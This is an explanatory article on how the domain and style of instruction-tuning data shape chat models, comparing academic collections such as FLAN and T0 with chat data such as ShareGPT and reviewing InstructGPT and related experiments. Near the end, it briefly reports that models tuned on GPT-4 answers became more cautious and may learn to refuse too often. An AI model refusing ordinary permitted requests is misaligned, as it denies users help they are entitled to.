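# How the Domain of Instruction-Tuning Data Affects Chat Models, and How to Choose Data for a Target Use

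## How chat models are fine-tuned, and what it means for data to match a use

Instruction-tuning data are requests paired with good answers. Developers use them to turn a general language model into a chat model, which answers people in conversation. Some collections come from academic datasets, where a typical task is to label a film review as positive or negative. Others contain real or imitated requests to an assistant, such as for a recipe, an email or a trip plan. The examples show the model how to answer the kinds of requests in the collection, but its users may ask for something quite different.

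### Three stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of web text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, Nathan Lambert explains that a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned one answers Paris. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, he says that, roughly, pretraining supplies knowledge and fluency and the next stage teaches the question-and-answer format.

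OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for how models are trained after pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it in three stages, each on a different kind of data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the pretrained model to reproduce one reference answer for each prompt, and is called instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. For InstructGPT, hired labellers wrote the answers to about 13,000 prompts.

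Next, a separate model, called the reward model, is trained to score any answer. Its training data, called preference data, consists of prompts, two or more answers to each, and a record of which answer a person preferred. The current or an earlier version of the chat model generates the answers, and people only rank them. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model (now called the policy) writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. Most recipes add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because without it the policy will over-optimise the score. The dataset for this stage consists of prompts without answers or human labels, and InstructGPT used 31,000 of them. Reward-model training and reinforcement learning together are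 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Fine-tuning data can therefore fail to match the later use in several ways. SFT data can contain the wrong prompts or the wrong answers. Preference data can contain the right prompts but compare answers unlike those the policy will later write. In reinforcement-learning data, only the prompts can be wrong, but the policy then depends on a reward model that may have been trained on different data.

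Fine-tuning recipes have grown since 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, uses about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Its last stage rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. For several 2026 models, developers also split training by domain. After a shared SFT stage, they train specialist teacher models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, then distil them into a single model. All of these recipes still start with SFT.

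### The chat template and the masked loss

Before training, software uses a chat template to turn each conversation into a single sequence of tokens. The template assigns each message a role, usually system, user or assistant, and puts special marker tokens around it. When the model is in use, software supplies everything up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces the marker that ends the turn.

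Any dataset fits into such a template. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, put twelve of them, academic and conversational, into the same one. They then trained with the usual SFT loss, which is the pretraining loss with the prompts masked out:

$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to an answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

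Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. An answer token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss. In a conversation with several turns, developers include either every assistant message in the loss or only the last.

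Because $m_j$ is zero on the prompt, this loss trains the model to produce the answers but not the prompts. The prompts still matter because the model learns each answer *given* the prompt before it. The gradient analysis in *EKLAV* (2026) shows that masking a token removes its direct loss, but later answer tokens still attend to it, so it continues to affect what the model learns. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to respond as the answers do in the situations the prompts present.

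Masking also means that some datasets train a model on far fewer tokens than they contain. Wang and colleagues report that prompts average 356 tokens and answers 31 in Flan V2, an academic collection. In ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users shared, prompts average 71 tokens and answers 358. The loss therefore covers about 8% of the tokens in Flan V2 and about 83% of those in ShareGPT. If a mixture contains equal numbers of average-length examples from each, ShareGPT supplies about 92% of the tokens that count toward the loss.

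Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, counted prompt tokens in the training loss instead of masking them. This helped most when there were few examples, or when prompts were long and answers short, as in academic data. On one selection of mostly academic data, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a fixed opponent's rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 chat-style examples with long answers, the share barely changed (33.1% against 32.9%). They attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. In their explanation, a model trained on very little answer text soon memorises it, and training on the prompts as well slows this.

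Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights on prompt and answer tokens across 525 training runs. The standard loss, which masks the prompt, did not come out best on average in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best weights beat it by 6.55%. This is weaker evidence against the standard loss than it seems, because each pairing had 35 settings and the comparison uses whichever scored best on the same benchmarks. Even if the weights made no difference, any given setting would have about a two-in-three chance of never ranking first in the 15 pairings. Six of the pairings did gain more than 10%, which is hard to attribute to chance, while the other nine gained less than 5%. A small weight on the prompt is probably worth trying, especially with academic data. Masking the prompt remains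 a common default, and the recipe in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) applies loss only to the assistant's text.

### Two items in one template

An academic multitask collection consists of many existing language-processing datasets that researchers have rewritten as instructions with reference answers. The best-known are FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN, which has ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets. Its classification tasks include a list of the permitted labels, so that the model does not spread its probability over the many ways of saying "yes".

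Chat-style data consist of requests like those people make to an assistant, with answers in an assistant's style. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote some examples by hand and took others from web forums and how-to sites. In the table, the academic example is invented and modeled on FLAN, while the chat example comes from LIMA, with its answer summarized.

| Item | After the user marker (no loss) | After the assistant marker (loss) |
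|---|---|---|
| Academic | "The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs. Does it follow that the museum had been closed? Options: yes, no." | "yes", then the end marker |
| Chat | A researcher is about to present a first paper at a large conference, fears being alone and overwhelmed there, and asks what to do. | A paragraph of reassurance; a list of tips, such as writing ahead to people whose work you admire, volunteering, and asking your adviser for introductions; a closing paragraph of encouragement; then the end marker |

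Both rows use the same template, so a shared template doesn't show that two datasets are similar. If "yes" is one token, the academic item trains the model on only two tokens, the label and the token that ends the reply, while the chat item trains it on a few hundred tokens of advice written in a particular tone and layout.

### Domain, style and quality

The two items differ in domain and in style. *Domain* is what the requests are about and which tasks they set, here inference from a passage and personal advice. *Style* is the form of the answer, including its length, layout, tone and whether it shows its reasoning. Either can change without the other. The museum question could be answered in a chat style, with a paragraph that quotes the passage, explains the inference and concludes that the museum had been closed. The nervous researcher could get a single line, such as "Email three people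 before you go." Zhou and colleagues made a similar change when they took 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and edited some of them to fit the assistant style of the rest of their dataset, which pairs varied prompts with uniform answers throughout.

Quality is also separate from style. Answering the museum question with "No" would fit the academic style perfectly but be wrong, and a warm, well-formatted list of tips can contain bad advice.

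Researchers use the word "domain" inconsistently. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) call it loosely defined and split it into topic and genre (the purpose of a text). When they asked people to label both, the labels were usable but rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, annotators reached 0.53 on genre for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. On broad topics, they reached about 0.52 for both lengths.

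At least for web pages, subject and form vary almost independently. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and found that the two shared very little information, about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an algorithm grouped the pages by overall similarity, the groups followed topic (0.46) far more than format (0.13). Someone who looks for training data similar to a target may therefore match its subject but not its form.

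In practice, quality is hard to separate from other properties of the data. Wettig and colleagues found that a popular quality filter for pretraining data also changes the mix of topics and formats, and that the changed mix alone could reproduce up to 84% of the filter's benefit. With a second filter, the mix alone did considerably worse. Zhou and colleagues tested quality in fine-tuning by training one model on filtered answers from the forum network Stack Exchange and another on unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale. But the filter also removed answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, so some of that difference may be due to style.

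Comparisons of academic data with chat data have the same weakness. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) compares datasets of trivia-like questions, whose answers are mostly shorter than a paragraph, with LIMA's open questions and multi-paragraph answers. The datasets differ in both domain and style, so the comparison can't show which of them caused a difference in results.

### Matching data to a use

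The *target use* of a model is the set of requests it will receive once deployed, together with the kind of answer wanted. *Domain match* is how closely the training prompts and answers resemble those of the target use. Data can match well on subject but badly on form. Domain match also depends on the dataset's *prompt distribution*, which is how often each kind of request occurs in it. For example, a dataset with a handful of advice questions among a million classification items is a poor match for an advice service.

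Current textbook advice, given by Lambert in the RLHF Book, is that the best prompts for instruction tuning have a distribution similar to that of the downstream tasks the developer ultimately cares about. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert extends this to all later stages, each of which needs prompts from the target tasks. He adds, however, that if other training follows SFT, the model can recover from some of the noise in its SFT data, and a developer does better to tune the whole sequence than to fixate on one stage.

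These two rules are a practitioner's advice, and neither is quantified. A result from LIMA suggests that a little data can fix some mismatches. Its original 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one exchange. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 such conversations and retrained, the share of replies they rated excellent in ten test dialogues rose from 45% to 76%. Ten dialogues is a small test, and other mismatches may need more than 30 examples. A developer who cannot match everything needs to know how much a mismatch hurts performance in SFT, in the reward model and in reinforcement learning, and what can be done at each stage.

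## How academic task collections fared on real users' requests

Researchers first produced instruction data in bulk by converting existing academic datasets. Models trained on three such collections, FLAN, T0 and the Flan 2022 Collection, could handle academic tasks that they had not trained on. But when OpenAI tested models trained on FLAN and T0 on its customers' requests in 2022, both did clearly worse than a model trained on about 13,000 prompts. The models differed in more than the domain of their data, so domain may explain only part of the result.

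### How researchers built the collections

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. The clusters include natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), reading comprehension, closed-book question answering (answering from memory), translation, sentiment analysis and coreference resolution (working out which noun a pronoun refers to). Most of the ten templates for each dataset state its original task, but up to three reverse it. A sentiment dataset, for example, also yields requests to write a film review. They took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset so that the largest would not dominate the training data, and limited answers to 256 tokens.

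In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) also used 62 datasets to train and test their model, T0, but they invited outsiders to write the templates. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote prompts in whatever style they liked, and the pool grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. In one template for paraphrase detection, an administrator of the question site Quora asks whether two posts ask the same thing and can be merged. This sounds like a request someone might send to an assistant, but the right answer is still just yes or no. Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on 39 datasets and two other versions, T0+ and T0++, on 49 and 55.

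The Flan 2022 Collection, also known as Flan V2, merges the earlier FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions collections and adds data for step-by-step reasoning, dialogue and programming (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *The Flan Collection*). It has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples.

### Scores on unseen academic tasks

All three teams wanted to know whether a model trained on many tasks could do a new one from the instruction alone, without worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call the zero-shot setting. Wei and colleagues tested this by holding out a whole cluster of tasks at a time. Before testing natural language inference, for instance, they trained a model on every other cluster except paraphrase detection, which they left out because it is so similar to inference.

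Their 137-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter pretrained model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. It also beat GPT-3 on ten datasets when only GPT-3 saw them. These counts use whichever template scored best on separate development data.

The gains depended on the task and the size of the model. FLAN beat its pretrained version on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. When Wei and colleagues trained models of different sizes, those with 68 billion parameters or more improved on unseen tasks, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

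Sanh and colleagues did get gains from small models. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, and a 3-billion-parameter version also improved. They suggest a different architecture, a different pretraining method and more varied prompts as possible reasons, but did not test which of these mattered. T0 also struggled with sentence completion. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest ending to a passage, its median accuracy rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompts.

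Longpre and colleagues compared the collections more directly by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on each. They tested it on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. In the zero-shot setting, the model scored 50.3% after training on Flan 2022, 46.1% on the T0 pool, 41.4% on the original FLAN and 35.6% on Super-NaturalInstructions. MMLU scores kept rising as they added tasks, up to the full 1,836, for all but the smallest of five model sizes. Removing Flan 2022's reversed tasks, in which the model sees an answer and writes the question, lowered the score from 50.3% to 41.7%.

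These tests are weak evidence of how well a model writes for a person. On T0's 11 held-out datasets, Sanh and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so a model could get every question right without generating any text.

Such tests can also influence which data developers keep. To set the proportions of Flan 2022, Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time and ranked the sources by their effect on MMLU. Removing the dialogue data lowered the score only from 47.3% to 47.1%, so dialogue ranked near the bottom. That is a good reason to leave dialogue out of a model for exam questions, but the ranking doesn't measure how much dialogue helps a chat model, because MMLU contains no conversations.

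### What people ask a model to do

Ouyang and colleagues had a record of real requests that customers had sent to early InstructGPT models through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The team removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per organisation, and asked contractors to sort the prompts into use cases. The examples in the table paraphrase ones the researchers wrote to resemble real prompts.

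| Use case | Share of requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear who goes to the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
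| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is from 1 to 10, and explain why |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished or unclear request |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of these requests. Classification and the two kinds of question answering, which dominate academic collections, make up about 18%. The real overlap is smaller, because some of the requests in that 18% call for a different kind of answer than academic datasets provide. A typical sentiment dataset, for example, labels each text but doesn't explain why the label is right.

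These customers were not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. Over 96% of the data was in English. The Playground also attracted people who were experimenting, and the sample leaves out requests from finished products.

ChatGPT has since reached a much wider public. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Language models classified one message from each, so no person had to read them. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance at about 29% and reports that seeking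 information grew from 14% to 24%. It also reports that writing declined from 36%, and Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives the later figure as 24%.

The first two headings both cover questions, but the questions need different kinds of answers. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information that is the same for everyone, while one who asks for a training plan wants practical guidance that depends on the runner's goals and fitness. Academic question answering is much more like the first request than the second. Tutoring and teaching, which also count as practical guidance, account for about 10% of all messages.

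About two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change a text that the user supplies, for example by editing, criticising or translating it. Writing made up 28.1% of messages over the whole sample, according to the newsletter forklightning, so nearly a fifth of all messages combine an instruction with a passage of text. Many academic tasks also pair an instruction with a passage, and translation and summarization appear in both. In this respect, ordinary users' requests in 2025 may be closer to academic data than those of the 2022 customers were, although the two studies use different categories, so their shares are not directly comparable.

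Use also varies a lot between products. Only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while a 2025 analysis by Handa and colleagues found that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat model. Part of the gap arises because the Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve a task from someone's job. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different users.

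The ChatGPT figures have a similar limit. OpenAI notes in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its consumer data leave out Codex (its coding product) and its business and education products, and so understate use at work. A developer who wants to match a target use should therefore rely on a sample of the product's own requests, even a small one, rather than the public average.

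### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues tested academic data on their customers' requests by training GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0++. Using one base model made this a test of the data, because the released FLAN and T0 models differ in architecture and size. FLAN had about 1.2 million examples and T0++ had 96 million, so they sampled one million from T0++ to make the two comparable in size.

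They saved checkpoints (copies of each model) during training and used their reward model to score each checkpoint's answers to a separate set of prompts. For both collections, the best checkpoint had been trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score levelled off after about 400,000, which suggests that more of the same data would not have helped.

Labellers then compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model, which is GPT-3 trained only on the labellers' answers. The prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters.

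| Model | Fine-tuning data | How often labellers preferred it to the SFT model | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 896,000 examples from T0++ | 26.8% | 79% |
| FLAN | 896,000 examples from FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| SFT model | 12,725 prompts with labellers' answers | 50% by construction | 73.4% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers' answers, then RLHF | 73.4% | (same model) |

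The margins of error are about 2 points for comparisons with the SFT model and about 4 points for InstructGPT's direct comparisons with FLAN and T0. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues call FLAN and T0 "slightly worse" than the SFT model. This understates the difference, because labellers preferred the SFT model more than twice as often.

Training on close to a million academic examples did help, though. When labellers rated individual answers to these customers' requests on a scale of 1 to 7, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3. They scored about the same as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt placed before each request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying out prompts, and the team used the best one.

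### How much of the gap came from the data

The SFT model is a fairer test of the data than InstructGPT because, like FLAN and T0, it had only supervised training. It won about 70% of the time against FLAN and 73% against T0. InstructGPT's wins of 78% and 79% can't be credited to the data alone, because it had also gone through RLHF.

Leaving ties aside, InstructGPT beat the SFT model by odds of about 2.8 to 1, while the SFT model beat FLAN by 2.4 to 1 and T0 by 2.7 to 1. By this rough measure, replacing academic data with labellers' answers helped nearly as much as adding RLHF. The measure is rough because the odds don't multiply exactly across comparisons. If they did, InstructGPT would have beaten FLAN 87% of the time, rather than 78%.

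The amount of training data cannot explain the SFT model's advantage. The academic models saw about 70 times as many different examples. Even counting the SFT model's 16 passes through its own data, they trained on more than four times as many. The SFT model's 12,725 prompts are also less varied than 12,725 separate instructions would be, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by showing different examples.

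Ouyang and colleagues helped the academic models by using a reward model, trained mostly on customers' prompts, to choose the versions of FLAN and T0 that best suited those customers. A developer with only academic data could not have chosen checkpoints this way. This gave FLAN and T0 no advantage over the SFT model, however, because the team used the same reward model to choose the final SFT model. The SFT model probably also had more tuning. The team tried five learning rates for it (settings for how far each training step moves the model) and several training lengths, but only two training settings for each academic collection.

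A bigger problem is that the same pool of about 40 contractors, following instructions from the same researchers, wrote the SFT model's training answers and judged the results. The SFT model was therefore trained to answer as these contractors thought an assistant should, whereas FLAN and T0 were trained on reference answers from academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues found that new labellers who had produced no training data ranked GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models much as the first group had. But these labellers came from the same suppliers, and the researchers report no such check for FLAN and T0.

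How much this matters depends on the question. A developer may regard the labellers' taste as part of the target use, since it defines the kind of answer wanted, and then a model that has learned that taste is rightly judged better. But the labellers' taste is a confounder if the question is whether the subject and type of the requests matter.

The source of the training prompts further weakens the argument for domain match. Only 1,430 of the SFT model's 12,725 training prompts came from customers. Labellers wrote the other 11,295 (89%), basing some on uses that people had described when they applied for access and making up others freely. The SFT data were probably still closer to real requests than FLAN was, but the comparison does not show what happens when a developer trains mainly on users' own prompts.

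The SFT answers were short, averaging about 43 tokens overall (38 for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts), compared with 31 in Flan V2. Long training answers, which distinguish many later chat datasets from academic ones, are therefore unlikely to explain much of this result.

That still leaves differences in the tasks, the variety and wording of the prompts, the tone of the answers, and the care labellers took with them, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is good evidence that a small set of purpose-written answers can beat a large academic collection on open-ended requests, but weaker evidence that domain was the reason. Later experiments that compare individual datasets are more useful for that question.

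### Why academic data may have fallen short

Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, summarization and translation, but customers mostly wanted other things.

This is plausible, but it may not be enough by itself. If FLAN had tied with the SFT model on everything except generation and brainstorming, its overall win rate of 29.8% would mean it won only about 14% of the prompts in those two categories. T0 would have won about 9%. Models that had mostly learned to give brief answers could lose that heavily, but it seems at least as likely that FLAN and T0 also lost on some of the more academic requests, where their answers may have been correct but too curt. Win rates for each use case would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues give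 only the overall rates.

Their second explanation is that public datasets rarely contain very diverse inputs, at least of the kinds that real users would send. FLAN has at most 620 templates, so many of its examples share the same wording. The academic results offer some support. In Wei and colleagues' tests, performance on unseen tasks improved as they added clusters of tasks, except for sentiment analysis, which added little. Performance had not levelled off when they ran out of clusters. The evidence on whether varied wording helps is mixed. Sanh and colleagues got better results from more templates per dataset, while Wei and colleagues saw hardly any effect.

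However, these gains were all on academic tests. The InstructGPT comparison came before the Flan 2022 Collection, so it cannot show whether 1,836 tasks would have pleased customers more than 62 datasets did. Longpre and colleagues, citing Chung and colleagues (2022), write that academic instruction tuning alone shows promise for producing answers people prefer on open-ended tasks. This fits the InstructGPT ratings, in which FLAN and T0 improved on plain GPT-3. An academic collection can make a pretrained model more useful to people and still be a worse choice than a few thousand well-written answers.

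Users do sometimes want a text classified or a question answered, so Ouyang and colleagues write that the broadest instruction-following model "would combine both types of datasets", academic tasks and real users' requests. Their scores support this. On DROP, a reading test whose questions require steps such as counting or comparing numbers, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without worked examples, and the SFT model scored 15.8. On SQuAD, another reading test, the score fell from 64.3 to 57.7, but on QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a passage, it rose from 42.6 to 45.2. Some of the losses may reflect style rather than ability, since all three tests measure how closely an answer's words match a reference, and a correct answer in a full sentence loses points.

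## What models learn from academic data and from chat data

A model learns several things at once from its training answers: their style, when to stop, how cautious to be, and particular skills such as arithmetic or programming. The InstructGPT comparison could not separate these effects. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, tuning the same pretrained model separately on each of twelve datasets and giving every resulting model the same tests.

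### Twelve datasets on one base model

The pretrained model was Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. The table shows eight of the twelve datasets, two mixtures and four of the tests. The prompts for MMLU, the exam questions, included no worked examples. The prompts for GSM, a set of grade-school math problems, included eight examples with the reasoning written out. TyDi QA has questions in 11 languages, each about a passage that contains the answer. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended requests, and GPT-4 judges whether each answer is better than one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

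| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Mean answer length (tokens) | MMLU | GSM | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | – |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Academic datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 4.2% |
| CoT | Academic datasets, with people's written reasoning | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 6.0% |
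| Dolly | Employees of Databricks | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 70.5% |
| Human mixture | People and academic datasets | – | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 35.0% |
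| Human+GPT mixture | All of these kinds | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 56.5% |

Models trained on Flan V2 and ShareGPT had nearly the same MMLU score, but GPT-4 preferred the Flan model's answer on about 1 in 30 requests and the ShareGPT model's on about 21 in 30. A developer who compared only MMLU scores would miss this difference.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) found the same split on LLaMA models of four sizes. Of the eight datasets tested, FLAN v2 gave the best MMLU score at every size and the worst score on an 80-prompt chat test, in which GPT-4 rated each model's answers against ChatGPT's. At 65 billion parameters, the model tuned on Open Assistant conversations reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the chat test, while the model tuned on FLAN v2 reached 48.4%.

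With larger base models, the gap between academic and chat data narrowed on exams but widened in conversation. FLAN's academic data led Open Assistant's chat data on MMLU by 7.9 points at 7 billion parameters, but by only 1.7 at 65 billion. Over the same range, FLAN's deficit on the chat test grew from 42 points to 51.

### Length and layout

A model tuned on 31-token answers learns to stop early, because the marker that ends a reply counts toward the loss. Models also learn the format and tone of the replies they are trained on. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT and comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts. When ChatGPT wrote a list, untuned LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the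 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% within the first 20 million tokens.

Models learn narrower habits from much less data. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found that, with the best training settings, 100 examples were enough to make more than 90% of a small model's answers conversational.

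### Showing reasoning

The math scores depend heavily on whether a model writes out its steps. Like Flan V2, the CoT (chain-of-thought) set comes from academic datasets, but people have added reasoning to its answers. It raised the GSM score from 14.5% to 40.0% when the model wrote out its steps. Wang and colleagues also ran the test with examples that gave only final answers, and the CoT model scored only 12.5%, against 7.0% for the untuned model. ShareGPT raised the score from 14.5% to 27.0% when the model could write out its steps, but lowered it slightly, from 7.0% to 6.0%, when it could not.

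CoT raised the GSM score, but Super-NaturalInstructions cut it to 4.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, the score fell from 39.3% to 4.5%. For the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, most of the drop came from a change in the form of its answers. It scored 3.3% on BIG-Bench Hard with step-by-step examples in the prompt, but 37.4% with answer-only examples, above the untuned model's 32.2%.

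The scoring method suggests a reason. The scoring program looks for the word after "So the answer is", and if the phrase is missing, it treats the whole reply as the answer. A model that has learned to stop after a sentence or two may never reach that phrase. This can't be the full explanation, because the 13-billion-parameter model also did badly with answer-only examples (9.4%, against 37.1% untuned).

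Small differences on GSM could be due to chance. The researchers used 200 of its problems, so a score near 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and Alpaca's 9.5% may not reflect a real loss. The changes for CoT, ShareGPT and Super-NaturalInstructions are too large to be chance.

### Skills and knowledge

Training a model on data for a specific skill can improve that skill. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming requests, raised the share of programming problems that the model solved on its first try from 16.2% to 21.3%, while Flan V2 lowered it to 9.0%. With ten tries per problem, however, the model solved more problems after training on the general-purpose GPT4-Alpaca (36.6%) than on Code-Alpaca (34.2%).

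Some apparent gains in knowledge are gains in following the test's format. ShareGPT raised the MMLU score by 7.0 points when the model saw no worked examples, but by only 1.3 when it saw five. With five examples, the untuned model could already pick up the answer format from them. Flan V2's gain shrank less, from 8.3 points to 4.8. This also explains why Gudibande and colleagues, who always gave five examples, found no MMLU improvement from training on conversations with ChatGPT.

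Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the same idea across many tasks. They tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on FLAN-style data and found that a tuned model's performance on a task correlates with how well its pretrained version does when it is given examples in the prompt. The tasks in the tuning data also affected performance. This suggests that academic data mostly lets a model use abilities it already has without needing examples, and gives extra help on tasks like those in the tuning data.

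Gudibande and colleagues provide the clearest case for matching data to a task. They tuned LLaMA on two sets of ChatGPT's outputs. The broad set had more than 80,000 examples, mostly conversations that users had shared. The narrow set had 6,000 short factual questions in the style of Natural Questions, a test of questions about facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

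| Base model | No tuning | Broad chat data | Narrow question data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The same source of answers helped or hurt depending on the kind of request. But the narrow set matched the test in format as well as subject. ChatGPT wrote it by imitating ten real items from the test's validation data, with lowercase questions and answers of only a few words. The test accepts only exact matches with the reference, so the chat model probably lost some points because of the format of its answers, as on the reading tests in the InstructGPT study. How many depends on whether the prompts included worked examples, which the paper reports inconsistently. It mentions three examples in its description of the tests but calls the test zero-shot in the caption to these results.

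TyDi QA, which scores word overlap with the reference answer, has a similar problem. Every chat dataset in the table except Dolly lowered this score by about 10 points or more. Answer length seems to explain the drop better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that training data with little multilingual content made the models forget other languages. The academic sets, which have short answers, all improved the score, while the model trained on Open Assistant lost 10 points even though that dataset is multilingual.

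### Why the scores do not isolate domain

The datasets in the first table differ in more than domain, as do those in other comparisons of academic and chat data. Strong chat models wrote many of ShareGPT's answers, which are much longer than Flan V2's. ShareGPT also has 169,000 examples, while Dolly has 15,000.

GPT4-Alpaca uses the same 52,002 prompts as Alpaca but replaces the text-davinci-003 answers with ones from GPT-4. This alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, with no change in domain. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of GPT-4's answers, because AlpacaEval measures wins against text-davinci-003, and a model trained to imitate text-davinci-003 will rarely beat it.

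The new answers also made the model more cautious. On prompts designed to draw out hateful text, the share of toxic replies fell from 58.1% to 1.2%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39.9% to 69.0%, but the share of informative answers fell from 99.9% to 87.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on GPT outputs learn to refuse too often.

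The training answers can come from people instead of a strong model. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, and models trained on them had win rates of 13.7% and 58.1%, respectively. Open Assistant's answers are more than twice as long, which may explain much of the difference, but it also has more examples and includes multi-turn conversations.

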